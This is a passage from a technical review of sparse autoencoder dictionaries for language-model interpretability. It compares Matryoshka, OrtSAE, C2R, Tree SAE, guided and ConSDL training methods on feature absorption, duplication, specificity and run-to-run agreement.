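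The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that would respond to both Korean text and citations will appear monosemantic if the router sends it only Korean text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard way of grouping similar data, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This suggests that much of the selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. The result may not carry over to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

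The 90% estimate itself is still untested by anyone outside Goodfire. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check it.

### What it would mean for dictionaries

If Goodfire's account is right, there is much less reason to train dictionaries on MLP activations. A trained model's neurons are fixed, so researchers wouldn't have to choose a width or L0, and the list of units wouldn't vary with the random seed. Hedging and a badly chosen L0 would no longer create mixtures, because both arise in training the dictionary.

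Neurons could also help show where a dictionary's mixed features come from. If a feature combines concepts that separate neurons already distinguish, the dictionary probably caused the mixing. If the same neurons respond to all of the concepts, the mixing may come from the model. On this account, many dictionary features for MLP activations should also be close to single neurons or small groups of them. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature was spread over many neurons, but they found it in a one-layer model from 2023, so the comparison needs repeating in a modern model.

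Redundancy would remain even if every neuron had a single meaning. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. The largest Gemma 3 model uses about 286,000 neurons per token, by inneratom-ai's measure. A dictionary might still help summarise this activity in fewer units, but its features would then describe groups of neurons.

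Dictionaries would still be useful for the residual stream and for embeddings like those Peng and colleagues studied. In both cases, researchers still have to deal with mixtures by choosing the dictionary's width, L0 and training method.

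## Training dictionaries against duplicate and mixed features

Several training methods aim to reduce duplicate features, mixed features or both. Researchers can also use these methods to test whether a change to the loss that makes features less alike makes them more specific.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller dictionaries that must each work alone. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features also had to reconstruct every activation vector without help from the rest. The loss adds up the five errors:

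Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features.

The earlier example of parent and child concepts shows why nesting discourages absorption. The parent occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 10%, and the sparsity penalty favoured a parent feature that switched off when the child was present. Suppose a smaller dictionary contains the parent's feature but not the child's. Its average squared error is 0.10 if the parent's feature stays on when the child is present, because it misses only the child's part, and 0.20 if the feature switches off, because it then misses both parts. The full dictionary reconstructs every input either way, so the nested loss favours keeping the parent's feature on.

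Nesting can also encourage hedging, because the smaller dictionaries lack features for many concepts. If the parent's feature writes p + 0.2c instead of p, the smaller dictionary's error falls from 0.10 to 0.072. The full dictionary's error rises from 0 to 0.008, so the total falls from 0.10 to 0.08.

At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. Tracking each first letter took about three features in the ordinary dictionary and one in the Matryoshka dictionary. The Matryoshka features were also less similar to their nearest neighbours. But the Matryoshka dictionary's reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

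The Matryoshka features repeated one another less, but their explanation scores, which measure how well short descriptions predict a feature, were about the same as the other design's. Pach and colleagues provide some contrary evidence, since Matryoshka SAEs did best on their MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are.

### Penalties on similar directions

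*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach, penalizing features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity. The paper reports 9% more distinct features, 65% less absorption and 15% less composition (the merging of independent concepts into one feature) than with ordinary SAEs. Comparing every pair of features in a large dictionary would take too much computation, so the method compares features only within random groups.

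*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead penalizes the squared overlap of every pair of decoder directions. When a dictionary has more features than dimensions, the total overlap cannot reach zero, so this penalty keeps pushing directions apart even if the dictionary contains no duplicates.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also take into account how features divide the inputs between them. For each feature i, they find the feature j with the most similar decoder direction. Averaged over all features, the added loss is:

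ρ² × (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, or zero if that similarity is negative. Z_i lists feature i's activations on a batch of inputs, and ‖Z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 on 100 inputs. A single feature that fires on all of them has ‖Z‖ = 10. Two features that each fire on a different half each have ‖Z‖ = 7.1, for a total of 14.1. Unlike ordinary sparsity penalties, C2R therefore discourages feature sharding.

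Jin and colleagues also prove that, under a certain condition, the sum of the two lengths rises as a child's feature takes over more of its parent's part. The condition held for 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. By their formula, though, the sum is lowest when the child's feature still carries a share 1/(1 + √R) of the parent's part, where R is the ratio of the squared activation of the parent alone to that of the child's own part. At the median R of 82, that share is about 10%. Only the factor ρ² can add pressure to remove this remainder, and it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular.

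### A comparison at the same width and L0

Jin and colleagues trained four designs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 100. The averages over five runs were:

| Design | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption rate | Explanation score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.931 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.931 | 0.9597 |
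| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.930 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.931 | 0.9628 |

The explanation score is the accuracy on a yes-or-no test of written explanations. The output score is 1 if replacing the original activations with the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it makes them as bad as deleting the activations would.

C2R reduced the similarity between neighbouring features by 70%, but the explanation scores differed by at most 0.0014, well within the uncertainty of 0.005 to 0.012 on each score. Less similar features were therefore no easier to describe. This doesn't rule out a gain in specificity, because the scores were already high and a feature can score well despite a second meaning.

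Lower similarity between features also didn't always mean less absorption. Matryoshka features were almost twice as similar to their neighbours as C2R features were, but had the lowest absorption rate. Jin and colleagues object that Matryoshka training harms reconstruction, but at this L0 it lowered the output score by only 0.0024.

The table also shows why dictionaries need to be compared at the same L0. BatchTopK's absorption rate was 0.49 at an L0 of 40 in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison, but 0.19 here. Jin and colleagues still got 0.19 when they trained on the same text collection as Bussmann and colleagues, so L0 probably accounts for most of the difference.

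Strengthening the C2R penalty from its weakest to its strongest setting reduced the average similarity of neighbours from 0.29 to 0.08 and absorption from 0.19 to 0.04. Explanation scores rose from 0.929 to 0.950 at the second-weakest setting, then declined to 0.917. The output score dropped noticeably, to 0.952, only at the strongest setting.

Two altered versions of the method separate the properties more clearly:

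| Version | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Absorption rate | Explanation score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.059 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Penalty on all pairs | 0.566 | 0.026 | 0.949 | 0.944 |
| No weighting by ρ² | 0.433 | 0.052 | 0.987 | 0.844 |

Both altered versions produced features that were easier to explain and much more similar to one another. Each version was run only once, and nobody would choose these dictionaries in practice because they reconstruct worse. But the results show that changing the loss can raise explanation scores and similarity together.

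Tests of features' effects give more support to the idea that less overlap makes features more specific. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features most relevant to one class of text, then checks whether a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes don't. Matryoshka scored 0.037, C2R 0.023, OrtSAE 0.006, BatchTopK 0.005 and TopK 0.004. This order exactly matches the ranking by absorption, but not by similarity. Absorption gives a narrow feature a second effect that isn't apparent from its inputs, so reducing absorption should make deletions more precise.

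The scores are small, however, and C2R performed about as well as ordinary BatchTopK on another test. That test measured whether changing features could alter one attribute of a city, such as its country, without altering another, such as its language.

### Building in a tree

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the dictionary. In their Tree SAE, each feature in a lower layer has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. The loss also requires each layer, together with those above it, to reconstruct the input. During training, the method periodically moves dead features to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

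The Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE both had much less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE in tests on one layer of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 features and L0 matched between 32 and 80. The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar explanation scores, but the Tree SAE's features were slightly more similar to their neighbours than the Matryoshka SAE's. The Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than either alternative, but had more dead features.

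Features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as evidence that they represent different things. This evidence is weak, because sharded features also fire separately. Showing that the features are not duplicates would require comparing their effects or the text that activates them.

The tree might also create mixed features. If training assigns an unrelated child to a parent, the child can fire only when the parent does, so training can favor a parent that responds weakly to the child's inputs. The feature for time expressions that was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat" came from a two-layer Tree SAE. That example fits this explanation, but Cao and colleagues found the pair by comparing activations and don't trace its cause.

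### Training with labels

Guided SAEs make chosen features more specific and let the rest of the dictionary adjust. Härle and colleagues roughly doubled the Feature Monosemanticity Score by giving each labelled concept its own feature. They also report that the guided features changed the model's output more effectively, with less loss of text quality.

Part of the gain in the score is expected, because the training directly optimizes for what the score measures. The gain also covers only the labelled concepts, which account for a tiny fraction of the 24,576 features.

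Even when labels gave a concept a reliable feature, they also didn't prevent other features from learning part of that concept, as with the separate features for "shall" and for swear words.

### Solving for each input separately

Choi and colleagues developed a method called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), mainly to make training runs agree. It has no encoder. For each activation vector, training repeats three steps:

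1. Find the feature strengths that minimise half the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, using 30 rounds of an iterative solver.
2. Keep the features with non-zero strengths and recalculate those strengths without the penalty, because the penalty makes them too small.
3. Hold the strengths fixed and adjust the decoder directions to reduce the reconstruction error and a similarity penalty.

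The similarity penalty compares each active feature with the most similar other feature active on the same input. If their cosine similarity s exceeds a margin μ, the penalty is (s − μ)², averaged over all such pairs.

Sharding, which a penalty on features that fire together would seem to miss, depends on two features having similar decoder directions and different encoder directions. ConSDL has only decoder directions, so the solver would assign identical strengths to two features with identical directions. Those features would always fire together and incur the penalty.

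#### Counting usable features

Choi and colleagues count a feature as usable if it is neither dead nor a duplicate. A dead feature fires on fewer than one in a million inputs. To find duplicates, they group the remaining features so that every pair in a group has a decoder cosine above a threshold, and count all the features in groups of two or more. They repeat this at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and average the four counts:

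usable share = 1 − (dead features + average number of duplicates) / width

Requiring every pair in a group to pass the threshold prevents a chain of gradually changing directions from becoming one large group. Averaging across the four thresholds avoids relying on a single cut-off. For example, Zhang and Wang's two determiner features have a cosine of 0.74. If no other features were close to them, they would be duplicates at two of the four thresholds, so each would count as half a duplicate.

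The measure is harsh because it excludes every member of a group from the usable share. If each feature in a dictionary had one exact copy, the usable share would be zero, even though removing one feature from each pair would leave a good dictionary. The measure also has the usual limits of relying only on decoder directions.

#### How duplicates inflate agreement

To measure agreement, Choi and colleagues match the features of two runs one to one and average the cosine similarity of the matched decoder directions. Repeating a feature that both runs find reliably can raise this average. Suppose each run has 100 features, of which 60 match perfectly and 40 have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with their match. Agreement is 0.72. If both runs replace 20 of the unreliable features with copies of the same reliable ones, agreement rises to 0.86, but each dictionary has only 80 different directions.

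Choi and colleagues found this effect when they removed the similarity penalty. The dictionaries have 12,288 features and an L0 between 108 and 130:

| Model | Similarity penalty | Agreement | Agreement without duplicates | Number of duplicates | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 0.85 | 0.78 | 5,564 | 55% |
| CLIP | Yes | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 | 100% |
| Pythia-160M | No | 0.84 | 0.79 | 3,191 | 74% |
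| Pythia-160M | Yes | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 100% |

For the fourth column, they removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.6 and measured agreement again. The apparent advantage of training without the penalty disappeared on CLIP and reversed on Pythia. Agreement alone would have made the version with thousands of duplicates look better. Comparing when matched features fire would not have revealed the problem either, because their activations were also more correlated without the penalty.

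Recalculating the feature strengths had a benefit separate from that of the similarity penalty. In Pythia, leaving out both produced 9,767 dead features and an agreement of only 0.29. Adding just the penalty still left 8,652 dead features, so penalizing duplicates does not make up for inaccurate feature strengths.

Across four models, three widths and three values of L0, ConSDL had an average agreement of 0.84, and almost 100% of its features were usable. Matching pursuit, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) applies to SAEs, chooses features one at a time to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. Its agreement was nearly as high, at 0.82, but only 76% of its features were usable. Matryoshka SAEs had almost no duplicates but the lowest agreement, 0.53, so a dictionary can have few duplicates without having high agreement.

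In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) try to make Matryoshka features more consistent by reusing them. After each training run, they keep the features that contribute most to the model's predictions, freeze their encoder directions and train the rest of the dictionary again. Seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B yielded a core of 197 features. Dictionaries built on this core improved on several benchmarks. However, the features they share aren't evidence that independent runs agree, because the method copies those features from one run to the next.

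Choi and colleagues also tested how well the single most relevant feature could identify a labelled concept. With 12,288 features and an L0 of about 128, ConSDL scored 0.73 on Pythia, against 0.72 for both TopK and Matryoshka. On CLIP it scored 0.52, against 0.46 for TopK and 0.42 for Matryoshka. The test depends on both specificity and sensitivity, so it is only indirect evidence about either. Since TopK and Matryoshka already had few duplicates, ConSDL's higher CLIP score probably comes from something other than reduced duplication, such as better estimates of feature strength.

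ConSDL reconstructs activations about as well as the alternatives, but training it at this width takes roughly ten times as long per token as training a TopK SAE. Choi and colleagues have tested it only on models with fewer than 200 million parameters.

### When related concepts have similar directions

A penalty on similar directions treats similarity as a fault of the dictionary. If the model itself represents two related concepts with similar directions, the penalty could distort both features.

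Suppose concepts u and v never occur together and their directions are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5). Two features with these directions would be perfectly specific. If a penalty forces the features to be perpendicular, the best symmetrical arrangement turns each one 15° outwards. Reconstructing u exactly then takes 0.97 of the first feature and 0.26 of the second, and the reverse holds for v, so each feature responds to both concepts. If only one feature may fire, each can remain specific, but every reconstruction has a squared error of 0.07.

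The penalty may instead reveal a third concept. The cosine between u and v would also be 0.5 if each were the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, with all three parts perpendicular and equally strong. A dictionary could then use three perpendicular features, one for each part. Each input would again activate two features and be reconstructed without error. Whether the penalty separates the concepts or mixes them therefore depends on whether the model represents the shared part as a concept, which can't be determined from reconstruction error.

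Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar, and their results suggest that the pressure to separate features is strong. The average cosine between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour was 0.104 for OrtSAE and 0.099 for C2R. For 65,536 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.09. Both methods therefore spread features out almost as if no two concepts were related, although the unchanged explanation scores suggest that most features did not become obviously mixed.

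A penalty on duplicate features can still allow related concepts to have similar decoder directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalizes the overlap between one feature's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, to discourage duplicates such as several features for "dog". Decoder directions of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8, but they incur no penalty if the encoder directions are (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67). Exact copies can't avoid the penalty this way because they share a decoder direction, so an encoder direction perpendicular to the copy's decoder direction would also be perpendicular to the feature's own.

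ConSDL's margin also permits some similarity between features, so the penalty doesn't force them to be perpendicular. Choi and colleagues compared a ReLU dictionary's feature for beer bottles with five ConSDL features that had similar directions. The five features responded to details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The cosines between them were around 0.5, and they often fired on the same images, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.36–0.57.

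But if the list of concepts has only one entry for "beer bottle", the dictionary now has five features for it, and all five count as usable because their cosines are below 0.6. Widening the dictionary makes such cases more common. Among ConSDL features that recurred across runs in the narrowest dictionaries, 45–55% had at least two counterparts in dictionaries four times as wide, compared with 12–37% for ReLU SAEs. A penalty with a margin does not push features apart beyond that margin, so a low duplicate count may partly reflect where the researchers set the cut-off.

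Synthetic data could show whether these penalties distort related concepts, because researchers can choose the true directions. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly. But they drew those directions at random in 768 dimensions, so nearly all were close to perpendicular and a similarity penalty had little to distort. A harder test would include families of concepts whose directions have cosines of 0.5 or more with each other, some with a shared parent concept and some without.
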